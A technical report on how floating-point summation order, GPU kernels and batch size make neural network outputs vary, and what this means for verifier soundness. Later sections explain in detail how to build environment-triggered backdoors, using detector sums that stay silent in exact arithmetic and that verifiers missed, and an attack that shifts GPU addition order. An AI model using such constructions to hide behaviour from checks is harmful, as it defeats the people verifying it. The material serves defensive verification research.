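| nnenum | – | – | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | – | – | 1 |

The counts include claimed violations without a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false proofs. They also depend on the tolerance. In 2025, every additional wrong result under the looser rule was a claimed proof that had counted as correct under the stricter one, including 12 from NeuralSAT. Some of these proofs may well be correct for the original property.

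PyRAT, whose developers say it maintains floating-point soundness, came third in both years, so a verifier can account for rounding and still be competitive. Neither competition required tools to give proofs of their claims that a separate program could check. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues both describe such proofs as a longer-term goal.

### Why exactness is not enough

For the network by Zombori and colleagues, a verifier that made no rounding errors would correctly find that C is 1 in real arithmetic for every x between 0.1 and 0.4, and would certify that all these inputs belong to the first class. But if the deployed network adds the bias to ω before subtracting ω, it computes 0 and puts them all in the second class, so the certificate is false in deployment for every input it covers.

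Murray's counterexamples to the exact rational certifier also come from rounding in a calculation that the verifier never performs. Zombori and colleagues conclude that a verifier must model the deployed network's number format and order of operations. If that order can vary, as it can on parallel hardware, the proof has to hold for every order the machine might use, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially with the number of terms being added.

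## Summation order, GPU kernels and batch size

A machine uses only a few of the many possible summation orders, and which ones depends on details that users rarely see. A GPU runs each operation as a kernel, a small program that thousands of threads execute in parallel, and a library usually has many kernels for the same operation. On a single machine, results can vary from run to run if a kernel adds numbers in whatever order its threads finish, and they can vary with the batch size, the number of inputs processed together, because the library may pick a different kernel or split its sums differently when the size changes. Results can also vary between GPU generations, because their circuits do not all round the same way.

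Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example in which adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a different order changes the bfloat16 result. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. The two small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding them first and then adding 1 gives 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding them one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap and the sum rounds back to 1 each time.

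### One matrix product, step by step

A fully connected layer multiplies a matrix of inputs, with one row per input, by a matrix of weights. Suppose there are 1,024 rows, each with 4,096 values, and the layer has 1,024 neurons. The GPU then computes about a million dot products, each with 4,096 terms.

1. **Tiling.** The kernel cuts the output into tiles, for example of 128 by 128 values, and assigns each of the 64 tiles to one of the GPU's cores. The core works through the 4,096 terms block by block. Within a block, tensor cores (circuits that multiply small matrices in one instruction) add several products at a time, in an order that depends on the hardware and the instruction.
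2. **Splitting.** Large GPUs have more than 100 cores, so 64 tiles leave many of them idle. The library may therefore cut each dot product into, say, four stretches of 1,024 terms and give each stretch to a different core. Programmers call this split-K, where K is the length of the dot product.
3. **Final reduction.** Each output now consists of four partial sums. A second kernel can add them in a fixed order. Alternatively, each core can add its partial sum to the output as soon as it finishes, using an atomic addition, an instruction that guarantees that every contribution counts but not when.

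The four partial sums can arrive in 24 orders. Swapping the first two doesn't change the result, because a + b equals b + a even in floating point, so at most 12 different results are possible. For the same reason, the order doesn't matter when there are only two partial sums.

Smaller batches produce fewer tiles, so the library is more likely to split. For a single row, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores. The batch size can therefore change the result in steps 1 and 2 even if the final reduction always uses the same order.

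### Atomic additions and run-to-run variation

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, measured how much results vary when the summation order is not fixed. Ten runs of an ordinary parallel sum on a CPU gave five different results, which differed in the last two of 17 digits. On GPUs, they repeatedly summed arrays of random float64 numbers, using atomic additions for the partial sums. With uniformly distributed positive numbers, the largest relative deviation grew with √n, as the probabilistic error bound does. It grew faster with normally distributed numbers, probably because their positive and negative terms largely cancel and the condition number rises with n.

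They also trained a small graph neural network to classify scientific papers using the citations between them. The network adds up information from each paper's neighbours using PyTorch's standard operation for this, `index_add`, which uses atomic additions. They trained it 1,000 times from identical starting conditions and got 1,000 different sets of weights, all with a similar loss. When training was deterministic and only the final predictions used atomic additions, about 12% of the output values still changed. The average relative change was under three millionths.

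Many networks avoid this problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, reports that multiplying the same two bfloat16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time. It says that a language model normally uses no atomic additions when it computes an output from an input. It rejects the popular explanation that language models give varying answers because GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, and quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example of that explanation.

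Even without atomic additions, results can vary between runs if the library picks kernels by timing them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes auto-tuning, in which the library runs short speed tests just before inference and keeps the fastest kernel. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues repeated such a search for nine matrix shapes in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). On the same GPU, the chosen kernel changed for one of the nine shapes because the best candidates were almost equally fast. Across three GPU models, the search chose the same kernel for only three of the nine.

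### When someone else influences the order

Ordinary run-to-run variation rarely pushes an input across a decision boundary. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, asked whether an attacker could make this happen more often without changing the input. They began with a linear classifier and points very close to its boundary. In this example, repeated runs covered less than a third of the range of outputs possible across all summation orders, so testing the same input 1,000 times can miss orders that change its classification.

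Their attack runs matrix multiplications in a separate process on the same GPU, which changes when threads finish and therefore the order of the atomic additions. The attacker tries different matrix sizes, using an optimisation method that requires only the predicted class, until the classifier tends to output the wrong class. When some addition order could produce the desired class, the attack on the linear classifier produced it in at least 82.7% of runs.

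They then attacked a ten-layer graph neural network. For comparison, they also searched directly for harmful orders, optimising the order as an ordinary attack optimises the input. This search assumes that any order can occur. The table gives the average number of correct classifications out of 500 across 100 trained models.

| Change to the input | Deterministic kernels | Ordinary atomic additions | Extra work on the GPU | Harmful order found by search |
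|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Targeted attack, size 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |
| Targeted attack, size 0.1 | 293 | 293 | 288 | 284 |

The first row shows that order alone can cause misclassification, though only for two or three inputs in 500. The paper's main claim is that standard tests may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%, and it links this figure to the middle row. But the number of correct answers in that row drops by 13, which is 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of the correct answers.

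The search is a heuristic and could miss an even worse order, although the paper presents it as a worst-case bound. The paper also assumes that any order can occur, which is pessimistic because a real GPU scheduler may never produce some of them. The attack on the graph network counts as successful if it causes misclassification in at least 75% of runs, and it fails at a threshold of 85%. It requires a shared GPU and a network that uses atomic additions, so it would not apply directly to a typical language model.

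### Batch size and server load

A language model's answers can also vary with batch size. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of a batch depends on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason language model services give different answers to the same question. The server would return the same answers if it received the same requests in the same batches, but users cannot control each other's requests.

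The article demonstrates the effect by computing the first row of a float32 matrix product once by itself and once as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results differ by up to 1,669. The products being added are as large as a million, and their absolute values add up to about two billion, so the difference is less than one part in a million of that total, which is well within the error bound for float32.

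Attention is the step in which a language model combines information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words). Its additions can be grouped differently for the same text, because servers store results for tokens they have already processed and often handle long prompts in pieces. Suppose a kernel adds terms in blocks of 32 and keeps stored tokens separate from new ones. With 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If all 128 tokens arrive together, it needs four blocks.

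To see how often this changes an answer, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature was zero, so the program always picked the most probable next token. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different versions. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

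The remedy is to make kernels batch-invariant, so that an input's output does not depend on the other inputs processed with it. For matrix products, the simplest method is to use one kernel configuration for every batch size. For attention, the kernel fixes the size of each block instead of the number of blocks. For example, it would split 1,000 stored tokens into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, regardless of how many cores are free. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

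LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes applying the same approach in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. In normal mode, 50 trials with varying batches produced up to 18 different outputs for prompts of the same length, while the deterministic mode always produced one. The deterministic mode also required changing where SGLang cuts long prompts, because a cut in the middle of a block would alter how the additions are grouped.

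### Different machines

Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same result on a different kind of processor. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) give an example in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* where two Intel processors label a picture as a shirt and an AMD processor labels it as a coat. The winning score is 0.50000011 on the Intel machines and 0.49999996 on the AMD one. In another example, the scores differ in the last digits, but all three processors agree on the label because the winning score is about 0.987.

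Schlögl and colleagues studied convolutional networks on 75 platforms. On CPUs, they attribute the deviations between platforms mainly to differences in the use of SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once and can therefore change how a sum is grouped. On GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm at run time. The five implementations that Jia and Rinard attacked also differed in their convolution algorithms. A compiler can also reorder additions.

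Tensor cores cause differences even when every kernel setting is the same. Cooper and colleagues cite tests showing that NVIDIA's tensor cores truncate low-order bits when they align numbers for addition, instead of rounding to nearest. The number of bits they keep varies between generations, and NVIDIA doesn't officially document it. The error bounds given earlier for a float32 running total assume correct rounding, so they don't apply to tensor cores without adjustment. Truncation also makes the mean-zero assumption behind the √n bound doubtful, because when the numbers are all positive, every error makes the sum smaller.

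On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a library may run a float32 matrix product on tensor cores in a format called TF32, which rounds the inputs to roughly float16 precision, unless the user turns this off. Settings that force deterministic operations do not remove differences between types of GPU. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, used such settings with the same software version and random seed on three types of GPU, and the training runs still diverged.

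To measure the effect on finished answers, Cooper and colleagues ran three language models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks, using three NVIDIA GPUs with different architectures (A100, L40S and H100). For 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark, at least two of the GPUs gave different answers with bfloat16 arithmetic and temperature zero. On a single GPU, grouping the problems into batches differently changed the answer in at most about 25% of comparisons.

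Differences of this kind can come from the prompt as well as from arithmetic. The prompt for one of the models automatically includes the current date. Before Cooper and colleagues held the date constant, runs that continued past midnight could differ on up to 37.6% of problems that otherwise showed no divergence.

### From a last-digit difference to a different text

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and, at temperature zero, picks the one with the highest score. If a rounding difference is large enough to reverse the order of the top two scores, the model picks the other token. That token becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow, so the rest of the answer can also differ, even if no later rounding difference matters.

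Yuan and colleagues show one such flip in bfloat16. In one configuration, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The margin between the scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities, so it fell from 0.125 to almost zero. Bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for scores in that range, a change in the last bit of a single score would be enough to close that margin.

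Cooper and colleagues measured margins at 2.6 million positions. Most were large, with medians between 4 and 19 depending on the model, but about 1% were below 0.1. For small values of x, the share of margins below x was roughly ρx, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17. If the hardware shifts a margin by Δ, the chance of a flip at one token is therefore about

p ≈ ½ ρ |Δ|,

where the factor ½ is there because only a shift towards the second token can cause a flip. The chance of at least one flip in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

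In bfloat16, changing the GPU shifted the margin by a median of 0.063. With ρ = 0.1, this gives p ≈ 0.003, so a 1,000-token answer has about a 96% chance of changing somewhere. With float32 calculations, the median shift was between 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, a 1,000-token answer has only about a 0.1% chance of changing, and a 10,000-token answer about 1%. These estimates are rough because they use the median shift for every token. When Cooper and colleagues used the full distribution of shifts, the median ratio of predicted to measured divergence was 1.5.

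Under this approximation, increasing precision tenfold reduces flips about tenfold. No level of precision eliminates them, because some margins are arbitrarily close to zero. Jia and Rinard used a continuity argument to show the same for classifiers with certificates.

When the generated text changes, the final answer can change too. Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, the standard deviation of bfloat16 accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was 9.15 percentage points. The average standard deviation of answer length was 9,190 tokens. AIME has 30 problems, so the standard deviation of accuracy amounts to fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard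 deviation of accuracy was about one percentage point, even though more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point. In float32, only 2.2% of those answers diverged.

The experiment shows that configuration matters, but it cannot settle the disagreement with Thinking Machines Lab. Every comparison changed the GPU type, the number of GPUs or the batch size, so the differences could have arisen without threads finishing in random order.

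### Remedies and their cost

Deterministic kernels remove run-to-run variation by adding partial sums in a fixed order. For plain sums, this has little effect on speed. In 2024 tests by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, the best deterministic version was 0.2% slower than atomic additions on an NVIDIA V100, 4.5% slower on a GH200 and about 2% faster on an AMD MI250X. Irregular operations such as `index_add` slow down much more when made deterministic. PyTorch's documentation also proved unreliable, since requesting a deterministic `scatter_reduce`, a similar operation, produced an error.

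| Remedy | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic `index_add` | H100, one operation | 161 instead of 12.8 microseconds |
| Deterministic graph network | H100, one prediction | 3.92 instead of 2.17 milliseconds |
| Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests | 42 instead of 26 seconds |
| Deterministic mode in SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 256 requests | 24% to 55% more time |
| Float32 throughout | language models | about twice the time and memory of bfloat16 |

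The vLLM figure comes from Thinking Machines Lab, which modified this open-source serving program but had not put much effort into optimizing the new kernels. The batch-invariant matrix multiplication alone lost only about 20% of performance compared with NVIDIA's library. For SGLang, LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with the two faster of three attention kernels. LMSYS compares this with the 62% slowdown in vLLM, but the tests used different workloads. In September 2025, LMSYS recommended SGLang's deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. It was deterministic on one or two GPUs, but larger groups still needed changes to the kernels that combine their results.

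Some chips avoid the problem by design. Shanmugavelu and colleagues also ran the graph network on Groq's LPU, which fixes the timing of every operation in advance. Each prediction took 0.066 milliseconds, about a thirtieth of the time the faster GPU version took. Two of the researchers worked for a Groq company, and the test covered a single small network.

Higher precision makes the differences smaller without fixing the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores weights in bfloat16 but converts them to float32 for each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full float32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast still gave different answers on different GPUs for up to 0.51% of problems. Rounding the float32 results back to 16 bits would not remove these differences, because two nearly equal values can lie on opposite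 sides of a rounding boundary. For example, Srivastava and colleagues show that the float32 sum of 10.02, 13.1628 and 0.2 rounds to two different float16 values depending on the order of addition.

ReproFuse, a system by Cooper and colleagues, combines float32 arithmetic with a fixed summation order. It avoids tensor cores and auto-tuning, and uses only operations for which the floating-point standard specifies every bit of the result. It splits each sum based only on the shape of the matrices, then adds the partial sums in ascending order. ReproFuse gave identical bits on all three GPUs for all seven matrix products tested, while LayerCast did so for none of the seven.

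ReproFuse eliminated the differences in complete answers for 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the other, the answers to one problem diverged because ReproFuse does not control the attention kernel, and the H100 used a different one. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, but this does not mean it is faster than ordinary bfloat16 inference.

### Recovering the order by testing

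To model a particular kernel, a verifier needs its summation order, which library and hardware makers often don't document. *Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents FPRev, a tool that works out the order from the outputs alone. It uses the loss of small numbers when they are added to much larger ones, the same effect Zombori and colleagues used to hide a backdoor.

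Suppose a function adds eight numbers: M, −M and six ones, where M is so large (2³⁰ in float32, for example) that adding a few ones to it has no effect. Any ones that the function adds to M or −M before the two cancel are lost, and the remaining ones count normally. If the result is r, then 8 − r of the numbers, including M and −M, were part of the sum when the two cancelled.

If M is in the first position and −M is in the fifth, a function that adds from left to right loses the three ones between them and returns 3. A function that adds each half separately before combining them loses all six ones and returns 0. If −M is in the second position, both functions return 6, because M and −M cancel immediately. By testing every pair of positions, FPRev can find which numbers the function combines first and reconstruct the complete grouping. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n numbers, but FPRev can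 usually test fewer by choosing each test based on earlier results. The same method works for a dot product if the other factors are set to 1.

The summation order found by a test applies only to the kernel that ran during that test. A different batch size, GPU or library version may use another order, so each needs its own test. If a kernel uses atomic additions, the order can change from one test to the next, and there may be no single order to recover. Reproducing a tensor core's result exactly requires knowing not only the order but also how many bits the core keeps and how it truncates them.

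### Repeatable outputs and false certificates

Determinism does not make a certificate true. If a kernel always uses the summation order that breaks Zombori and colleagues' network, every run violates the certificate in the same way. Batch invariance would only make the violation occur at every batch size.

Determinism makes the problem easier to define and test. Without batch invariance, the deployed network is not a single function of its input, so a counterexample found with one image at a time may disappear when the server processes 32 together, or the reverse. With a fixed summation order, one run shows what the network does with a given input on that machine, although a certificate still has to cover all the other inputs in the region.

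A fixed, known summation order also gives the verifier less to prove, because it has to account for only one sequence of roundings in each dot product instead of one for every kernel the library might select. If the kernel uses atomic additions, ordinary interval analysis can miss some of the orders in which the partial sums arrive, as the next section explains. However, a proof for one fixed order covers only that order, so the operator would have to recheck it after changing the GPU or updating the library.

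## Soundness for the mathematical model and soundness in deployment

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) use the effects of precision and summation order to make a general argument against neural network verifiers. They call a verifier theoretically sound if whatever it certifies is true of the real-arithmetic model, and practically sound if whatever it certifies is true of every output the deployed network can produce. They claim that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of is practically sound, even if it handles its own rounding correctly.

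### The argument

For a region of inputs, a verifier typically computes an interval for each score or margin, and certifies the region if the interval rules out a change of class. The argument then has three premises:

1. A theoretically sound verifier guarantees that its interval contains the output of the real-arithmetic model.
2. The deployed network computes a floating-point output instead. The execution environment (the number format, library, hardware and batch size) determines which outputs are possible.
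3. An interval that contains the real-arithmetic output need not contain the floating-point outputs.

Together, these premises imply that a certificate can hold for the model but fail in deployment. Premise 1 is the definition of theoretical soundness, and the measurements in the previous section support premise 2. Premise 3 is less obvious, because rounding errors are usually tiny and a verifier's intervals usually have some slack. Szász and colleagues prove that the intervals can still fail to contain both kinds of output, even when they are computed with interval analysis or its variants, which verifiers use to protect their own calculations from rounding.

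Practical soundness always refers to a particular environment. Each input has exactly one output if the environment fixes the number format and the order of every sum, but can have many if the batch size varies or a kernel uses atomic additions. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) defines a floating-point network as a set of weights together with a summation order, which lists the pairs to add at each step. All sums of the same length use the same order. Under this definition, a server whose kernels change with the batch size runs several networks with the same weights.

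Neither kind of soundness implies the other. Suppose a network's output is 1 in real arithmetic but always 0 on the deployed machine. The interval [1, 1] is then theoretically sound but practically unsound, and the reverse holds for [0, 0]. Someone using the network needs practical soundness, but a practically sound certificate may become invalid when the hardware changes, while a theoretically sound one remains true of the model.

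### Interval analysis on three numbers

In a set of slides, *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, Szász (2025) applies interval analysis with directed rounding to the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in float64. Just above 2⁵³, neighbouring float64 numbers are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them. The machine rounds such ties to the number whose last bit is zero, here 2⁵³.

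| Order of additions | Float64 result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 2⁵³) + 1 | 2⁵³ | [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | [2⁵³ + 2, 2⁵³ + 2] |

All three intervals contain the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2, so all three are theoretically sound. But if the verifier adds the two ones first, its interval is the single point 2⁵³ + 2. A deployed network that adds the ones to 2⁵³ one at a time outputs 2⁵³, which lies outside that interval. Rounding outwards doesn't help, because it widens the interval only where the verifier's own calculation is inexact, and every step is exact when the verifier adds the ones first.

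If the verifier adds in the same order and number format as the deployed network, its interval always contains the deployed result. Suppose the network adds two computed values a and b, which lie in the intervals [a₁, a₂] and [b₁, b₂]. Then a + b lies between a₁ + b₁ and a₂ + b₂. Rounding never swaps the order of two numbers, so the rounded value of a + b is at least a₁ + b₁ rounded down and at most a₂ + b₂ rounded up. The same reasoning applies to each later addition.

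If the order of operations is fixed, an interval computed in float32 also covers a network that runs in float64. Every float32 number is also a float64 number, so rounding down in float32 never gives a higher result than in float64, and rounding up never gives a lower one. But a verifier that works in higher precision than the deployed network can miss outputs that a less precise verifier would cover. In float64, the interval for (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is [1, 1], but a float32 network computes 0.

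### Why sorting does not help

The verifier could instead sort the numbers and always add them in a standard order, but this doesn't work in general. It does work in the example above, where starting with the largest number gives the wider interval, which contains the results of all three orders. One counterexample is 2⁵³, −2⁵³, 1 and 1, whose exact sum is 2.

| Order of additions | Float64 result | Interval |
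|---|---|---|
| Largest magnitude first: ((2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1) + 1 | 2 | [2, 2] |
| Smallest magnitude first: ((1 + 1) + 2⁵³) − 2⁵³ | 2 | [2, 2] |
| (2⁵³ + 1) + (1 − 2⁵³) | 1 | [1, 3] |
| ((2⁵³ + 1) + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 | [0, 4] |

Adding in either sorted order is exact, so the verifier gets [2, 2], but a deployed network that adds in another order can output 0 or 1. Sorting by signed value fails too, because adding from the most negative number to the most positive also gives [2, 2]. The opposite direction works here but fails if the two ones become minus ones.

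Trying every order is only practical for very short sums. There are 15 ways to group the additions of four numbers and more than 34 million for ten, and a neuron often has hundreds of inputs. A verifier could search for just the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but Szász and colleagues conjecture that this problem is NP-hard. If they are right, no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP.

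Kao and Wang prove in *Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Computing Numerical Summation with Provably Small Errors* that finding the summation order with the smallest worst-case error is NP-hard when the numbers have mixed signs. They measure an order's worst-case error as u times the sum of the absolute values of all its intermediate results. An efficient method for finding the best order would also solve 3-partition, the known hard problem of deciding whether a list of numbers can be divided into groups of three with equal sums. This makes the conjecture plausible but does not settle it, because the result concerns the smallest error bound, while a verifier needs the largest and smallest results that the machine can actually produce.

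Even if the conjecture is true, good approximations may be easy to find. Kao and Wang also give a fast algorithm for their own problem, which finds an order whose worst-case error is at most 2(⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉ + 1) times the smallest possible. For 1,000 numbers, this bound is 22 times the smallest possible error.

### Sums that detect the environment

Szász and colleagues use these differences to build environment-triggered backdoors, planted behaviours that appear only under a certain precision or summation order. Such a backdoor needs a detector, a sum that is constant in real arithmetic but whose computed value varies between environments.

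The precision detector computes s = ω + 1 − ω from left to right. With ω = 2²⁴, s is 0 in float32, because float32 numbers just above 2²⁴ are 2 apart and ω + 1 rounds back to ω. In float64, s is 1. A later neuron can use s to compute a switch, ReLU(1 − s), which is 1 in float32 and 0 in float64. In real arithmetic s is always 1, so a backdoor connected to this switch is off for every input.

Three other detectors, Order1, Order2 and Order3, use the same effect as the examples above to respond to the order of additions. A longer sum can distinguish several ways of adding. Suppose a neuron adds 2⁵³, then 512 ones, then −2⁵³ in float64. The exact sum is 512.

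| How the machine adds | Float64 result |
|---|---|
| One number at a time, from left to right | 0 |
| Two halves of 257 numbers each, then the two subtotals | 256 |
| Eight running totals, each taking every eighth number | 448 |
| All the ones first, then the two large numbers | 512 |

If the machine sums from left to right, it adds each 1 to 2⁵³, and rounding discards it. If it sums the two halves separately, it loses only the 256 ones in the first half. The second half contains −2⁵³, but float64 numbers just below 2⁵³ in magnitude are only 1 apart, so the ones there are kept. A processor that handles eight numbers at once may keep eight running totals, in which case it loses only the 64 ones in the same total as 2⁵³.

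A later neuron can compare the result with a threshold, so whoever sets the weights can choose which of these machines activates the backdoor. Placing the two large numbers elsewhere in the sum makes the result depend on other features of the summation order. FPRev, the tool described in the previous section, reconstructs complete summation orders in a similar way.

### The MNIST experiment

Szász and colleagues added their detectors to an MNIST classifier and ran the networks in environments that differed in precision, library, device and batch size. Accuracy was either 98.11%, which is normal for an MNIST classifier, or 0.11%, depending on the environment. Random guessing would get about 10%, so at 0.11% the backdoor must be turning almost every correct answer into a wrong one.

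The same weights can therefore give a good classifier in one environment and a useless one in another, and changing the batch size can be enough to cause this. The Order3 backdoor was an exception. It did not activate in any environment tested, and that network's accuracy was always 98.11%.

They also tested several well-known verifiers on these networks. Every verifier missed the backdoors in the Precision and Order3 networks.

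The Precision result matters more in practice because people often verify a network in one number format and run it in another, and the accuracy measurements show that such a change can activate the backdoor. If the backdoor is off in real arithmetic, a certificate that ignores it is still correct about the real-arithmetic model, which is all that most verifiers claim to analyse, so the result does not mean that the verifiers have a bug.

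The Order3 result shows that the verifiers do not account for every possible summation order. But since the backdoor never fired, the experiment did not show those certificates to be false in any environment. Their soundness in practice depends on whether any machine that will run the network adds in the order that Order3 detects. Users could reasonably ignore this backdoor if they plan to run the network only in the tested environments, but not if they don't know what hardware it will run on next year.

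An accuracy test in the deployed environment would reveal these backdoors. A detector's result does not depend on the input, so an active backdoor affects the whole test set, and accuracy falls to almost zero. An attacker could avoid this drop by adding a second condition, such as the bright corner pixel that Zombori and colleagues used, so that the network fails only for certain inputs in certain environments. A buyer would also have to repeat the test for every batch size and device in use, because a good result for one does not guarantee a good result for the others.

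### A bound that holds for every order

The argument by Szász and colleagues shows that an interval computed for one order can miss the result of another. It doesn't rule out an interval that works for all orders, and the rounding bound from the beginning of this report provides one. For a sum of n numbers without multiplications, it is

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γₙ₋₁ Σ|xᵢ|.

The order doesn't matter, because no number can pass through more than n − 1 additions, however the machine groups them.

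This works for the sum of 2⁵³, 512 ones and −2⁵³. With 514 numbers, the factor is γ₅₁₃, or about 513 × 2⁻⁵³ in float64. The absolute values add up to 2⁵⁴ + 512, and multiplying this by the factor gives 1,026 plus a negligible remainder. The exact sum is 512, so every order of addition must give a result between 512 − 1,026 = −514 and 512 + 1,026 = 1,538. This interval contains all four results in the table, including the 0 that a verifier would miss if it added the ones first. A verifier using this interval could not rule out that the detector is on, so it would not certify the network.

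The interval is about three times as wide as the true range of results, which is 0 to 682 with ordinary rounding. Results can exceed 512 because the machine rounds 2⁵³ + 3 up to 2⁵³ + 4, so three ones can add four to the sum.

The error measure that Kao and Wang use gives a tighter interval. Each addition contributes an error of at most u times its result. In this sum, no intermediate result can be much larger than 2⁵³ + 512, because adding −2⁵³ only makes the total smaller. With 513 additions, the total error is at most about 513, so the result lies between about −1 and 1,025. The lower end can hardly be improved, since one of the orders produces 0.

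### The price of not knowing the order

A verifier that knows the order can often do much better. For a sum from left to right, *Floating point numbers are real numbers* (2016) gives the computed result in the form

(x₁ + x₂)(1 + θₙ₋₁) + x₃(1 + θₙ₋₂) + … + xₙ(1 + θ₁),

where θₖ is the combined effect of k roundings and is at most γₖ in absolute value. The later a number enters the sum, the fewer roundings affect it. If the machine adds the 512 ones first, then 2⁵³ and finally −2⁵³, the two large numbers pass through only two additions and one addition. The bound is then ±3 instead of ±1,026.

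This example exaggerates the benefit, because two numbers account for nearly all of the error. If all the numbers have a similar size, knowing that the machine adds from left to right only halves the bound. Knowing that it adds in blocks shrinks the bound more, by a factor of about 16 for the 1,000 numbers in 40 blocks from the first section.

The order-independent bound extends to a whole network. For a neuron with n inputs, the verifier first computes an interval for the exact sum over all inputs the neuron might receive. It then moves both ends outwards by

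γₙ₊₁ (Σ|wᵢ| max|xᵢ| + |b|),

where b is the bias and max|xᵢ| is the largest magnitude that input i can have. Each product has one rounding from its multiplication and at most n more from additions, which is why the factor is γₙ₊₁. This covers every position at which the machine might add the bias, including the one that makes Zombori and colleagues' network fail. A ReLU adds no rounding error, so the verifier can apply it to the interval and pass the result to the next layer. In practice it would also have to round its own calculations outwards.

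The same approach handles uncertainty about precision if the verifier uses the u of the coarsest format in which the network might run. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the float32 bound is about ±4, so the interval runs from about −3 to 5 and contains the 0 that float32 produces. The float64 bound is less than 10⁻⁸, so the resulting interval would exclude 0.

A verifier can therefore achieve practical soundness for any summation order without searching through the orders, as long as the machine follows the standard rounding model. Finding the exact extremes is conjectured to be NP-hard, but soundness doesn't require them. The bound is small for a typical float32 layer, but it can be too wide to certify anything if the machine keeps its running totals in a 16-bit format.

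Murray relies on an order-independent bound of this kind and lists several existing verifiers, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, that account for the network's floating-point execution. At least for machines that follow standard rounding rules, this list conflicts with the claim by Szász and colleagues that all state-of-the-art verifiers fall short. A later section describes how these tools work and how much certification they lose by accounting for rounding.

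Developers can also change the deployed calculation instead of widening the verifier's intervals. According to *Parallel Algorithms for Summing Floating-Point Numbers* (2016), many recent summation algorithms compute the exact error of each addition along with its rounded result. If a program keeps all these errors and rounds only once at the end, the order of the additions no longer affects the result. This requires extra computation for every addition, and neural network libraries don't normally do it.

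### Where the standard model fails

The order-independent bound is guaranteed only if every operation has a small relative error. Overflow is the simplest exception. The largest finite float16 number is 65,504, so 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 gives infinity if the machine adds the two positive numbers first, and 60,000 if it subtracts first. The usual error bounds don't cover infinity, so Murray's certifier checks for overflow before it uses the rounding bound. If the absolute values of the products add up to less than the format's largest number, with a little room for rounding, no order of addition can overflow.

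Results very close to zero need the small additive term mentioned earlier. The term must be larger if the software replaces such results with zero, as TensorFlow does in float32 and float64 but not in float16. Even then it is tiny, so it is easy to include.

Tensor cores are harder to account for because they truncate instead of rounding correctly. The error then depends on the largest number in the group they add, which may be far larger than the result. A bound based on the sum of absolute values could still work, but its constant would depend on how many bits the hardware keeps, which is undocumented. Murray notes that error analyses already exist for accelerators that accumulate float16 products in float32, and leaves adding them to the certifier to future work.

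A change of algorithm can also invalidate the bound. The bound holds for any order in which the machine adds the products, but the Winograd algorithm for convolution computes different products, and so does a program that merges two layers into one. Both give the same result as the original computation in real arithmetic, but their rounding errors need a separate analysis.

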